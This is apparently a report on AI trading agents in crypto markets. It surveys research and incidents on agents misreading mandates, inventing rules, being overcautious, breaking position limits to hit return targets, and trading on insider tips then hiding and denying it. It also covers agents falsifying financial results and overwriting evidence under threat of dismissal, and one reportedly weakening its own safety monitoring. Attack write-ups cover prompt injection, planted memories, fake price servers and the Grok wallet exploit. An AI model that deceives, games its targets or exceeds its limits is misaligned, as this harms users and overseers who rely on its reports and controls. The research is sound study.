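They also described a measure that resists gaming under certain conditions by penalising losses more steeply the closer they come to wiping out the account. In one simple version, where lower scores are better, an unchanged month scores 1, a month that halves the account scores 4 and a month that loses 90% scores 100. Offsetting that one 90% loss would take more than 200 years of 2% monthly gains.

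### Traders that learn from a score

A poor measure does more damage when software trains on it. In reinforcement learning, a program tries many actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher numerical reward. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026) describes a crypto trading program whose reward included a strong penalty for volatility. On two coins, it learned to hold nothing, which avoids volatility completely. These results came from single training runs, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

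A bot rewarded only for profit can learn to manipulate the market. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026), the program had to start and finish with no holdings, so it couldn't profit by simply owning something that went up. It still learned to profit by moving the price with its own trades, although it was given no model of how prices would respond. An ordinary user's orders are too small to do this in the bitcoin market, but they might be large enough in a thinly traded coin. The user could then face legal trouble for trades they did not foresee.

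Training a language model on profit can also worsen its reasoning. In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model only for choosing Chinese shares that beat the market. In a four-month test it returned 37.6%, against 32.6% for the untrained model, but its rate of unsupported claims rose from 1.9% to 22.5%. On US shares, which it had not trained on, it returned 12.6%, against 16.9% for the untrained model.

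One attempted fix, multiplying the return by a score for the quality of the reasoning, created a new loophole. On a losing trade, this rewards bad reasoning, since a 10% loss counts as −9 with a score of 0.9 but only −5 with a score of 0.5. The model's average reasoning score did fall, from 0.71 on profitable trades to 0.58 on losing ones. A better formula removed the loophole and nearly eliminated unsupported claims in the Chinese test. The model's US return recovered to 15.3%, still below that of the untrained model.

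*A Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading* (2025) recommends combining several measures, including return and the risk of loss. This makes it harder for a bot to score well with one extreme strategy, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give each measure, and the right weights differ between users.

### Extreme targets and short contests

A user who tells a tool to turn $1,000 into $10,000 may not realise how much risk the target requires. If every trade is a fair bet and the account can't go below zero, no strategy has more than a one-in-ten chance of reaching it. Any better odds would make the average result higher than $1,000, and fair bets can't raise the average.

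Fees turn fair bets into slightly losing ones, which makes large bets more likely than small ones to reach a profit target. Suppose each bet pays even money but wins only 49% of the time, and the user wants to double $1,000. Staking everything at once succeeds 49% of the time. Betting $100 at a time until the money doubles or runs out succeeds about 40% of the time, and betting $10 at a time succeeds less than 2% of the time, because the small disadvantage adds up over more bets. A tool built only to hit the target should therefore stake the whole account on one trade. Most users would rather keep the $1,000, but the tool has no reason to leave it alone, since doing nothing can't reach the target.

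Short contests create a similar incentive. If one bot earns a guaranteed 1% while each of 20 others stakes everything on a separate coin toss, the careful bot wins only when all 20 lose, which happens about once in a million contests. The winner will almost always be a reckless bot that got lucky, and someone who copies it from a leaderboard takes on the same risk.

Asking a language model to set its own profit goal can make it go bankrupt more often. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) let six small models choose between stopping and taking one of three gambles, all of which lost money on average. The models went bankrupt in about 36% of games when the prompt included that request, compared with 19% without it. Telling them to maximise their reward had no such effect. With the goal prompt, the models also raised their targets during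 play in 25–37% of games, so the goals often failed as stopping points.

In a separate slot-machine game, letting models change their stake was especially dangerous. One model went bankrupt in 5% of games when it had to keep its first stake and in 85% when it could change the stake each round. These models are now old, and slot machines differ from markets. The models also set their own goals, so the experiments don't directly test what happens when a user sets an extreme one. Still, a hard limit on raising stakes after a loss would be a sensible precaution for any agent with a profit target.

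### Are these the user's mistakes?

A provider could object that the users chose these settings and the bots obeyed them. That defence is reasonable if the users understood the choice, which depends largely on what the provider showed them before they activated the bot.

The provider can calculate most of the relevant figures in advance. Binance's formula for the profit on each completed pair of grid orders uses only the range, the number of grids and the fee. The loss at the bottom of the range is as easy to calculate. A setup screen for the grid above could show that $540 will become $360 if the coin falls to $60. For the doubling bot, it could show the possible $2,550 loss next to the $10 gain.

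A general warning is much less useful. Binance's *What is Futures Grid Trading?* says the bot adds buy positions as the price falls, and warns that customers use it at their own risk. A customer could read both statements without learning how much money they might lose.

Software can also check a mandate written in plain language. Barton and colleagues suggest that the interface flag a request to hold a coin permanently if the user has also chosen a short holding period. If the user only asks the agent to "outperform", the interface could ask which coins to trade, when to sell and how much risk to take. In DX Terminal Pro, users who specified exit conditions or changes to settings made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked the agent to outperform or pick winners. Users who write precise instructions may be better traders, so this doesn't prove that the wording made the difference.

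If the provider showed a clear worst case and the user went ahead, a loss of that size is not a divergence. But if the screen showed only a 151% annualised yield, the user has a much stronger argument that the result went against their evident interest, even though the bot may have followed its rules perfectly.

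## How do AI agents misread, override or misreport what their users asked?

A grid bot follows its settings exactly, so a careful user can work out in advance what it will do. An AI trading agent interprets its instructions, the state of the account and the market each time it runs, so it can go wrong even when the user has chosen a sensible goal and the provider has nothing to gain. It can also misreport its actions, and a user who relies on those reports may never notice its other mistakes.

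### Lobstar Wilde's mistaken tip

In February 2026 an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger about $300 worth of a crypto token but sent its entire holding, which had a market value of around $450,000. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had created the agent and given it a Twitter account, access to trading software and a wallet with $50,000 of the cryptocurrency Solana. Strangers had then launched a token named after the agent and given its wallet 5% of the supply.

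Soon, when someone begged the agent for money online, it would buy a few hundred dollars of the token, send them that amount and post a mocking comment.

In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash (writing as pashpashpash) traced the mistake to a crash. A tool name in the agent's conversation had exceeded a 200-character limit, and the model's provider rejected every request after that. Pash had to start a new session, which wiped the conversation. The agent's files survived, but the agent had never written down that the wallet already held about 52 million tokens. The software normally prompts an agent to save important facts before it compresses a long conversation, but the session crashed before that step could run.

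Pash told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. It relearned its habit of tipping beggars from them, but did not learn what its wallet already held. A user then asked for 4 solana, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought roughly $300 of the token, saw a balance of 52 million and assumed it had just bought them all. It sent the entire balance, about 1,500 times the intended amount.

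The agent could have avoided the error by checking the balance before the purchase as well as after it, or by reading the size of the fill. A hard limit of $500 per transfer would have stopped the payment despite the error. Pash at first suspected a prompt injection, but a stranger's request was enough to trigger the payment without any planted instructions.

The $450,000 is a paper value, the number of tokens multiplied by the latest price. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, an article on a crypto news site, puts it at $441,000 and reports that the recipient sold everything within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000. The tokens were 5% of the total supply, and there were not enough buyers for that many at the going price, so the recipient got only about 9% of the paper value. Pash could hardly have sold them for $441,000 that day either. After the publicity, the same number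 of tokens was worth almost $550,000 on paper.

The publicity also brought trading fees into the agent's wallet, which held over $300,000 by the end of the weekend. The transfer was plainly a divergence, but someone who checked only the balance would have seen $50,000 grow sixfold in a few days.

Some traders wondered whether the episode was a stunt. The transfer is recorded on the blockchain, but the explanation for it depends on what Pash said. The agent got the amount wrong in its own public explanation, posting that it had tried to send $4 when the beggar had asked for 4 solana.

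### Instructions in DX Terminal Pro

Most misreadings are much smaller and only become visible over many decisions. DX Terminal Pro, the 21-day trading event discussed earlier, produced one of the best records of them because its developers logged each decision from the user's instructions to the completed trade. 3,505 users each funded an agent with real ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, and the agents traded 12 memecoins, which are coins with little purpose beyond speculation. Users could pause their agent or withdraw unspent ether, but they couldn't choose individual trades.

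Each user set five controls, on a scale from 1 to 5, for how often to trade, how risky the coins should be, how large to make each trade, how long to hold and how widely to diversify. Users could also write instructions in their own words and give them a priority and an expiry date. About every five minutes, the software combined all of this with prices, holdings and recent history into a prompt for a language model, Qwen3-235B, which had to buy, sell or wait.

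The software then checked each order against hard limits, such as those on trade size and slippage. Of the orders that passed and went to the blockchain, 99.9% settled. That is a good result for the software, but it doesn't show whether users wanted those orders.

Barton and colleagues, who ran the event, revised the prompt 24 times in the three weeks before launch. They tested it on groups of about 2,000 agents and compared versions on 3,000 saved situations. These comparisons kept the market, portfolio and settings the same, so they are good evidence that the wording caused the changes in behaviour.

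In 57% of sell decisions, the model's reasoning cited a rule that did not exist, such as "Hierarchy rule #2" or "Rule A". The agent's memory made this worse, because an invented rule could reappear in a later prompt and look like established policy. The team removed wording that sounded like law, told the model that its earlier decisions were not precedents, and banned made-up rules and thresholds. The share of sell decisions citing invented rules then fell to 3%.

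In their September follow-up, Barton and colleagues report that fabrications appeared in 13.3% of trades at the start of the live event and 6.1% three weeks later. Throughout, they also appeared in 41–54% of decisions to wait. These figures cover different decisions from the pre-launch test, so they can't show how much of the problem returned. But a developer who relied on the 3% figure would have greatly underestimated how often fabrications occurred in the live event.

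The order of the prompt also mattered a great deal. Agents cited the sentence about fees far more often once it came first, and the order could also defeat a user's own instructions. Text that a user had marked as high priority was supposed to override the general guidance on how often to trade, but the general guidance came first in the prompt and still blocked trading in 68.6% of the decisions to wait. The team solved this by putting the exceptions before the rule.

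Agents also treated loose numbers as targets, as when some kept trading back towards "up to 33%". The same happened with the control for trading activity, where the team had given each level a rough minimum for how often the agent should wait. Agents at the highest level, 5, then traded in 8.3% of their turns, compared with 12.9% at level 4 and 10.7% at level 3, so a user who moved the control from 3 to 5 to get more trading would have got less.

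Replacing the numbers with comparisons put the levels back in order. In the live event, trading rose from 2.8% of turns at the lowest setting to 16.8% at the highest. The trade-size control also worked well. Agents spent about 2% of their available ether at level 1 and about 95% at level 5.

Another failure came from a rule under which the event's organisers periodically eliminated the coin with the lowest market value and compensated its holders. Holding a crashing coin could therefore be better than selling it, but when a coin called DOGPANTS crashed in testing, the agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours. The prompt had described the crash before the compensation. Barton and colleagues put the compensation first, without telling the agents what to do, and this produced the largest single improvement of the pre-launch period.

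All of these agents used one model in one unusual market with very high fees, and other models may misread different sentences. But users of any trading agent usually can't see the full prompt into which the provider has inserted their instructions.

### When settings and words disagree

A user might set trading activity to the lowest level and then write that the agent should trade aggressively. In DX Terminal Pro, such instructions increased trading, but only within the range that the setting allowed. Barton and colleagues found that agents at the lowest level traded in 3.95% of their turns when given insistent instructions, compared with 1.51% without them.

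The lab's later system, DXAP, had the same five controls, and its agents traded perpetual futures. When the written strategy conflicted with the control settings, these agents routinely followed the strategy. They traded far more often than their setting called for if the strategy required it. A user who moved the same contradictory mandate from one system to the other would have got opposite results, and could not have seen the change coming from the controls.

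Either outcome could be a divergence, depending on which instruction mattered more to the user. Barton and colleagues point out that users regard the controls as commitments, which is a good reason not to let a stray sentence override them. The software could follow the stricter instruction until the user resolves the conflict. This would delay some trades the user wanted, but a missed trade is usually easier to correct than an unwanted one.

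Agents were much better at following a number that left little room for interpretation. When DXAP users wrote a specific leverage in their strategy, the leverage agents used followed it closely, with a rank correlation of 0.84 (1 would be a perfect match in order). Instructions about how to reason were less effective. The developers required the model to calculate how far the price could move before liquidation and state this before opening a position. It did so in only 45% of cases, and the positions were just as large when it did.

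An agent may also keep following an instruction after its user deletes it. One DXAP agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and it was still citing the strategy three weeks later. Barton and colleagues treat this as contamination from the agent's memory, the notes it keeps between turns. Those notes can still contain an instruction after the user has deleted it from a settings page.

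Clearing an agent's memory whenever the mandate changes would stop it from following old strategies, but the Lobstar Wilde case shows that this is dangerous, so the agent would first need to reload its balances and open positions from the exchange. Barton and colleagues found that a short, current record labelling the source of each item was more useful than open-ended memory.

Users who gave concrete instructions also tended to get better results. The follow-up paper repeats the earlier finding that these users made a profit 4.2 times as often, but compares them with the median user rather than with people who gave vague instructions. The most successful group in the event was the 87 owners who used the controls and the strategy form but never the chat, and 41% of them finished with a profit. These results are only correlations, because users chose how to instruct their agents.

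### The effect of a displayed list

A trading agent can only consider what its prompt contains, and the provider decides most of that. DXAP agents could trade about 100 contracts, but their prompt included a list of nine "movers": the three biggest risers, the three biggest fallers and the three most heavily traded. Barton and colleagues found that 46.5% of new positions were in contracts on this list, compared with the 8.9% expected if the agents had chosen at random.

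Agents might look for big movers even without the list, so the study compared contracts on either side of the cut-off to test whether the list itself affected their choices. The third-biggest riser appeared on the list and the fourth-biggest did not, although their market conditions were very similar. Selection jumped 1.75-fold at the cut-off, with an uncertainty range of 1.49 to 2.06. In the raw counts, agents chose the third-biggest riser 290 times and the fourth-biggest 160 times.

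No user had asked for the top three to receive this advantage. The list came from a ranking by price or volume, and nothing suggests that the lab was trying to promote a particular contract. But a provider that wanted to direct money towards a coin could achieve a lot by adding it to a list like this. It wouldn't need to secretly order the agent to favour the coin, and the agent could truthfully report that nobody had told it what to buy.

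### Limits that give way to a target

An agent may also understand a restriction and break it to reach a goal. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight language models on 828 economic tasks, including managing a portfolio with a limit on the size of a risky position. In one version of each task, the user explicitly asked the agent to break a rule. In another, the agent had a performance target and was not asked to break a rule.

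None of the eight models exceeded the position limit when the user asked them to. When given only a return target, two models exceeded it in 92% and 94% of their actions, and two more did so over 30% of the time. The models probably focus on the rule when asked to break it, but on the return when given only a return target.

When asked, an agent may firmly say it would never go over a user's limit, and even refuse an order to do so, but still go over it the next week because it is behind on its target. Ling and colleagues also ran agents for 30 periods with increasingly hard targets. Some obeyed the rules at first and began to break them later, so a successful trial in the first week does not show that an agent will keep obeying them.

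The position-limit result was extreme. Across every kind of task, including some on privacy and discrimination, the models broke the rules in 8.5% to 40.6% of their actions. Overall, six of the eight models broke fewer rules when they had only a target than when the user asked. The two safest, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4, broke rules at fairly similar rates in both cases. Some models are much safer than others, and GPT-5.4 broke explicit numerical rules only 3.5% of the time, but a limit that matters should still be a hard limit.

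### When the model is more cautious than its user

Agents can also depart from their instructions by taking less risk than the user asked for. Barton and colleagues saw this before the launch of DX Terminal Pro, when some agents left their ether idle although the user's strategy and risk settings justified buying. The team had to track buying and selling over each agent's first 30 turns to catch the problem. It arose partly because the agents gave too much weight to fees and misunderstood the event's compensation rule. In the affected group of test agents, the share of money invested rose from 42.9% to 78.0% after the correction.

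Suppose a user has $1,000 in such an account and the coins rise by 10%. The account gains $78 if 78% is invested, and about $43 if 42.9% is invested. If the coins fall by 10%, it loses the same amounts. The cautious agent behaves the same way in both cases, but it seems to be disobeying the user when prices rise and making a wise choice when they fall.

Most users of DX Terminal Pro lost money, so an agent that refused to trade would often have left its owner better off. Barton and colleagues also found provisional evidence in the lab's later system that restraint helps. A prompt urging restraint scored better than prompts that supplied more information, and prompts tended to score better the less they led agents to intervene. The researchers are wary of this result because they have had to retract similar ones.

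Caution protects the user most clearly when the mandate is vague or the user may not have understood the risk. An agent told to turn $1,000 into $10,000 by Friday should explain the odds and wait for an answer. This takes little effort, and the user can still insist. If the agent quietly buys something safer instead, the user will still believe they have the position they asked for and may make other decisions on that basis.

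Caution within one account can also increase the user's total risk. Someone with $20,000 of bitcoin in another wallet might tell an agent to bet $2,000 on a fall in the price, as partial insurance. An agent that can see only its own account might reasonably regard the bet as reckless and keep the money in cash, leaving the user without the insurance. Doing nothing is also the wrong choice when the user has ordered a sale to limit losses. When calculating their violation rate, Ling and colleagues exclude cases in which a model took no action, because an agent that abstains hasn't necessarily behaved safely.

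Users can't count on models to be cautious, either. The DXAP agents, which ran mostly on a newer model from the same Qwen family, typically used fivefold leverage whether markets were calm or volatile. An agent that is overly cautious about a fee can therefore still be careless about borrowing. An auditor can usefully ask whether the user gave a clear instruction and understood its risk, and whether the agent told the user it wasn't going to follow the instruction.

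### The insider-trading experiment

If an agent admits that it broke its instructions, the user has a chance to respond. *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is a well-known demonstration of an agent that hides the breach instead. OpenAI's GPT-4 played Alpha, an automated investment manager at a fictional company that was pressing it for better results. A colleague then sent it private news of a coming merger. Trading on such a tip is insider trading, which is generally illegal.

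GPT-4 used the tip to buy shares and then left the tip out of its report to its manager, Amy. The prompt did not tell it to lie. Changing the instructions had a large effect on how often it made the trade, and it traded less often when they strongly discouraged such behaviour.

GPT-4 is long obsolete, but researchers still use the scenario. In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran it on seven openly available models with four sets of instructions, ranging from ethical to ruthless, and five kinds of pressure. They repeated each combination 100 times. They also compared a single agent with a team of three, in which one agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy and the third traded and wrote the report. Some trading products divide the work similarly.

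| What happened | One agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the private tip | 35.4% of runs | 68.2% of runs |
| Hid the tip in the report, if it had traded | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Still denied it when asked directly, if it had hidden it | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all three | 31.0% of runs | 62.2% of runs |

Teams were much more likely than single agents to make the forbidden trade, but both usually concealed it once they had made it. The threat to the agents' existence had the strongest effect. Under that threat, teams denied the trade in 87% of all runs, compared with 36% for single agents. Instructions to behave ethically made little difference for teams, whose rate was still 80%.

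An automated judge classified the reports, and the models are small or old by current standards. A firm's private merger tip is also far from what someone running a crypto bot at home would encounter. But the same sequence of events could easily occur there, because an agent that has used leverage against instructions faces the same choice when its user asks how it made the money.

### Did the models mean to deceive?

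*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) argues that such experiments are weaker evidence of deceit than they seem. It gives the example of a machine that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on a tip and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time the machine will trade and deny it, and an observer might call it deceitful, but it has no aim. Language models also choose their words partly at random. In the 2023 experiment the setting for this randomness was fairly high, so the model may have produced a misleading sentence even though it gave a truthful one a higher probability. Once the misleading sentence was in the conversation, it could influence everything the model wrote afterwards.

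He also objects that the experimenters supplied the role, the pressure and the opportunity. GPT-4 may have been continuing a familiar story about a crooked trader, so its behaviour doesn't show that it had a deceptive goal of its own.

To test this, Shkolnikov returned to the trading scenario with two newer models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, and measured how strongly each favoured a false answer before it answered. The preference for hiding the tip was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when Amy did not know about the tip than when she did. Random answers would show no such difference, so the models' preference depended on whether there was anyone to mislead.

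The effect varied greatly with the wording of the question. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively worded questions, but only 8 and 1 with negatively worded ones. Another part of the experiment supports his objection. Telling the models outright to present the trade as the result of public analysis, rather than only giving them a motive to conceal it, increased concealment by 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen.

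If the account shows a leveraged position and the agent denies opening one, the report is false and the user should stop relying on it, whether or not the agent meant to deceive them. The cause matters more to whoever has to fix the agent. If the agent tends to hide things from people who couldn't otherwise find out, telling it that the user has the exchange's own records might make it more honest. This is easy to try, but nobody should depend on it.

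### Faked figures and denials

In a similar test, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Survive at All Costs*, asked four models to calculate a firm's annual results from its raw financial files and report them to the board. They told each model that repeated losses would lead to its dismissal and that there might be nobody checking all its work. The firm made a profit in the first two years and a loss in the next three.

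All four models reported the profitable years correctly every time. By the third year of losses, three of them reported a false profit in four runs out of five, and Qwen3-235B did so in two out of five. The models also often overwrote the raw files, which destroyed the evidence. Qwen3-235B did this every time it faked a report. When asked about the changes, every model except GLM-4.5 denied altering the data even after seeing proof.

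Five runs per model are too few for precise rates, and the prompt practically invited misconduct. But the same version of Qwen3-235B was trading real money in DX Terminal Pro at about the time this research appeared. Its agents there could not alter the blockchain's record of their trades, but an agent that keeps its own spreadsheet of results on a user's computer might be able to alter it.

Agents also make false reports under milder pressure. In Ling and colleagues' economic tasks, deceptive actions such as leaving out a fee or downplaying a problem made up 7.0% to 28.1% of the relevant actions, depending on the model. The automated judge tended to miss downplaying, so the true rates may be somewhat higher. ABC News reported that in October 2026 OpenAI described an agent that had weakened its own safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so.

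Training can reduce the problem considerably. Onyame and colleagues trained their models on general examples of honesty, none about insider trading. The share of runs in which a single agent traded on the tip, hid it and kept denying it fell from 31% to 16%, and for teams it fell from 62% to 30%. In a further stage, a small honest model guided each model's answers word by word, which cut the rates to 6% and 15%. The models still did nearly as well on standard tests. But a team that deceives its user in 15% of runs under pressure is too unreliable to be the only source of information about an account.

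### False statements without pressure

Agents can give false reports even when they face no threat and have no secret to hide. Holders of perpetual futures regularly pay each other small sums called funding, which keep the contract's price close to that of the asset. DXAP's simulated accounts did not include funding, and none of the 14,596 recorded fills involved any, yet Barton and colleagues found agents claiming income from it. On most real exchanges such a claim would sound normal, and a user would have to check the account's payments to discover that the money did not exist.

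The lab no longer accepts an agent's own profit figure as evidence and calculates results from the fills instead. An agent can also misinform its user by mistake. In one of the lab's tests, 14.9% of tool calls failed even though the connection reported success. The responses arrived normally but contained error messages. An agent that missed such a message could tell its user that a protective order was in place when the exchange had rejected it.

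Explanations can mislead even when every fact in them is correct. In a separate test, Barton and colleagues replayed real trading situations 18,560 times while swapping the coins' names, using 383 names in total. Models chose coins named after animals more often than others. Their explanations cited market data, which may well have been accurate, but the names had also influenced their choices. Someone reading the explanations one at a time would have found sensible reasons for each trade and no sign of the preference for animals.

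## How can outsiders turn a user's tool against them?

Anyone can create a coin and name it, and the name can affect whether an agent buys it. Outsiders may also be able to corrupt the news an agent reads, the prices its data tools return, the notes it keeps or its record of what the account holds, or steal the key that authorises its orders. Other traders can also exploit an order once the agent sends it. Rule-based bots don't read news, so planted text can't mislead them, but thieves can still steal their keys.

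### False news and planted instructions

Prompt injections can arrive through web pages and social media posts. *SoK* (2026), a survey of financial agent security, points out that coin names and the notes attached to blockchain transactions can also carry planted commands.

Newer models ignore many of these commands. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 and a smaller model, Claude Haiku, each operated a wallet through ten tasks, six with traps. Opus avoided five of the six, including a false invoice. Haiku tried to comply with two of those five, but a safety filter in the surrounding software blocked it.

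The remaining trap worked on both models. It was a deposit into a fake bridge (a service for moving coins between blockchains) that appeared in technical documentation. A list of approved addresses stopped the deposit. When the researchers scripted the same attack and used a language model to judge the transaction, the model did not block it. Twenty runs are too few to estimate rates reliably, and the agents had information that they were on a test network, which may have made them more or less careful.

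False information is harder for a trading agent to resist than a planted command, because the agent can refuse a command hidden in a news article but is supposed to act on the news itself. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) therefore classifies false information as an attack that an agent pursuing a trading goal does not resist.

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025) measured the effect of several such attacks. The researchers gave agents $5,000 each to trade about 100 Nasdaq stocks, replayed the market of October 2025 and corrupted one part of the system at a time. One agent chose its own tools and steps, while the other followed a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and order.

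The free-form agent made 11.59% in the month with genuine news. It made 5.26% when the researchers replaced the news with invented crises and breakthroughs but left prices unchanged. At one point during the invented news, it had 77% of its money in a single stock, though its holdings had been just as concentrated with genuine news.

The fixed-sequence agent returned 5.83% with the false news. It never put more than 19% of its money in one stock and kept most of the account in cash, so a false story could do less damage. The return does not prove that the agent detected the false stories, because the researchers did not report a run of this agent with genuine news, and it earned only about 1% in their other untampered runs.

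### False prices and account records

An agent usually gets its prices from a tool that somebody else runs. In another trial, Yan and colleagues replaced that tool with a fake data server that showed normal prices until a set date, then listed Microsoft at $200 and Apple at $100, about 60% too low. The agent treated this as a crash and bought both. The next day the server showed normal prices again, and the agent sold everything to lock in a gain of about $3,000 that existed only in the false data. A day later it still incorrectly counted nine Apple shares among its holdings.

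A second price source would have exposed a 60% error immediately. It would be much less useful against a server that was wrong by half a percent, because reliable sources can differ by that much when prices are moving.

The researchers also altered the agents' instructions, their stored trading history and the holdings they saw in their accounts.

| What the researchers altered | Free-form agent's return | Fixed-sequence agent's return |
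|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 7.81% fell to 0.89% | 0.91% fell to 0.57% |
| Stored trading history | 7.81% fell to 1.88% | 0.99% fell to −0.17% |
| Current holdings | 7.81% rose to 9.83% | 0.91% fell to −61.02% |

With altered instructions, the free-form agent made 391 trades instead of 47. The study left out fees, which would have made the result worse in a real account.

The false holdings produced the most extreme results. The free-form agent was repeatedly told that it owned none of a certain stock, so it kept buying more. The stock happened to rise, and the agent made more money than it had without the attack. Its owner would have seen a good month and had no reason to complain, even though an outsider was in effect choosing the portfolio.

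The fixed-sequence agent had the opposite problem. It always saw a positive holding, so it sold again and again. The account allowed short selling, the sale of borrowed shares, which loses money when the price rises. The agent's positions averaged about six and a half times the account's value, and it lost 61% in a rising market. In both cases, a separate log of the real trades stayed correct, so comparing that log with the holdings the agent saw before each order would have caught the error.

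These tests replayed one month of data, with no fees or slippage. The researchers also gave themselves access to the agents' files and prompts, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. The results show how much damage a successful intrusion can do, but not how likely one is.

### Planted memories

An agent that stores false information can act on it weeks later, after the original message is gone. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on ElizaOS, a popular framework for building crypto agents. Bots built with it managed over $25 million at the time.

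The Princeton-led team first asked an agent for money in a social media reply, and it sent them real cryptocurrency. Telling the model to treat outside text as data, not as instructions, stopped this attack.

The warning did not protect the agent from false memories. The researchers planted a false history in its memory through the chat platform Discord. When someone later asked the agent on X, formerly Twitter, to make a transfer, it sent the test coins to the researchers' wallet instead. ElizaOS kept one memory for all its users and platforms, so a victim might never have seen the message that caused the loss.

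In a larger test on simulated crypto tasks, instructions planted in outside data almost never worked against Claude Sonnet 3.7, one of the newest models at the time. Attacks that planted memories still succeeded 55.1% of the time against the strongest model. Models seem more likely to act on what is in their own history than on messages from outside. Prompting them to ask for confirmation before any payment did not reliably help.

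Extra training worked much better. Training a small Qwen model on examples of these attacks cut their success rate on simple tasks from 85.1% to 1.7%, and the model still did its ordinary work. All of these models are now old, and the *Proof-Gated Signing* test of newer models did not include planted memories. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory attacks.

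*AI Trading Agents*, a guide from the crypto exchange Bitfinex, recommends periodically checking an agent's memory for entries it could not plausibly have picked up from trading. For payments, it is safer to keep the approved addresses on a settings page that the agent can't edit, so a false memory can't change them.

### Stolen keys and hijacked bots

Thieves can often use the keys that connect a trading bot to a customer's exchange account, without having to fool a model. 3Commas runs bots that rely on such keys. In December 2022 somebody published about 100,000 of them, and the company's chief executive confirmed that they had come from its service. SiliconANGLE's *Crypto trading service 3Commas confirms massive API key leak from hack* (2022) reports that a group of traders had already lost about $22 million.

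Attacks on customers' exchange accounts had begun in October. According to 3Commas' *Notice on API data disclosure incident*, the company at first suggested that phishing or malware was the most likely cause. It later asked exchanges to cancel every connected key. The person who published the keys implied that an employee had sold them, but 3Commas said its internal investigation found no evidence of this. Customers could have lost money without ever clicking on a suspicious link.

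Bitfinex says many of the exposed keys carried more permissions than the bots needed. But a thief can still profit from a key that can only trade, by making the victim's account overpay for a little-traded coin that the thief is selling.

Chat-based bots have a different weakness, because a message can be enough to move money. Bankr carries out crypto trades requested in plain language and automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it. One of those accounts belonged to Grok, xAI's chatbot. In May 2026 an attacker gave Grok's wallet a membership token that unlocked transfers, then used a coded message to get Grok to request a transfer. Bankr sent the attacker three billion DRB tokens, worth about $174,000, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*.

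Bankr's founder said that an earlier version of the software had ignored messages from Grok to prevent this kind of attack, but that the developers had dropped the safeguard when they rewrote the program. A user who had checked Bankr's defences before the rewrite would have had no way of knowing that the safeguard was gone. The attacker later returned about 80% of the money.

On 19 May Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 more wallets, and promised to reimburse the owners. The cause is less clear this time. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System After Hacker Breaches 14 Crypto* (2026) quotes a security specialist who suspected that the link between Grok and Bankr had been manipulated again. One victim saw no sign of a login to his account, which suggested that the attacker had obtained the wallets' private keys some other way.

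Outsiders can also misuse a bot by breaking into its control panel. In March 2025 an intruder got into the dashboard of aixbt, an AI agent that comments on crypto markets, and prompted it to send out 55 ether, worth roughly $100,000 (The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025)).

In October 2026 a thief took about $953,000 from nine users of Bloom, a trading bot on the messaging app Telegram. According to a blockchain analysis cited in BTC-ECHO's *Krypto-Hacker stiehlt 1 Million USD*, the thief made small test transfers, then emptied the wallets in 94 seconds, and signed every transaction with the victims' own private keys. Bloom promised full refunds but could not yet say how the thief had obtained the keys.

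Some downloadable bots exist only to steal. A security advisory, OSV's *MAL-2026-4209* (2026), lists nine software packages that posed as trading tools for the prediction market Polymarket and sent users' private keys to the attacker. *Fake AI trading agent steals crypto wallet passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a supposed trading agent that replaced the wallets in a user's browser with fake copies. Limits set inside such a program don't protect the user, because the attacker wrote the program.

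### Sandwich trading

An outsider can also profit from an order that the user intended. In a sandwich attack, a trader buys just before a user's purchase, which pushes the price up, and sells just afterwards. The University of Illinois (2025) compares the result to a hidden fee.

These attacks mainly affect exchanges that run as programs on a blockchain, where people trade against a pool of two assets. Suppose a pool holds $100,000 and 100,000 coins, and sets its price by keeping the product of the two amounts constant. Ignoring fees, a user who spends $1,000 should receive 990 coins.

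An attacker who expects the user's order buys first, spending $5,000 for 4,762 coins. This raises the price, so the user's $1,000 buys only 898 coins. The attacker then sells the 4,762 coins back to the pool for $5,093 and makes $93. The user ends up with about 9% fewer coins than they would have received without the attack, and the bot's log will show a normal purchase.

A slippage cap limits the damage. If the user had set it at 1%, the trade would have failed unless it delivered at least 980 coins, so the attacker could have cost the user no more than about 10 coins. But if the cap is too low, more trades fail when prices are moving, including sales that the user urgently wants.

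*No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) looked for these attacks on six blockchains between July 2023 and June 2026, concentrating on orders that were supposed to have some protection. It found 28.0 million attacks on Solana alone, which made the attackers $383.4 million before fees, or about $14 per attack. The attacker's profit is only a rough guide to the users' losses, though in the example above the two are almost equal. The paper found no persistent attackers on Arbitrum or Monad, two of the other blockchains.

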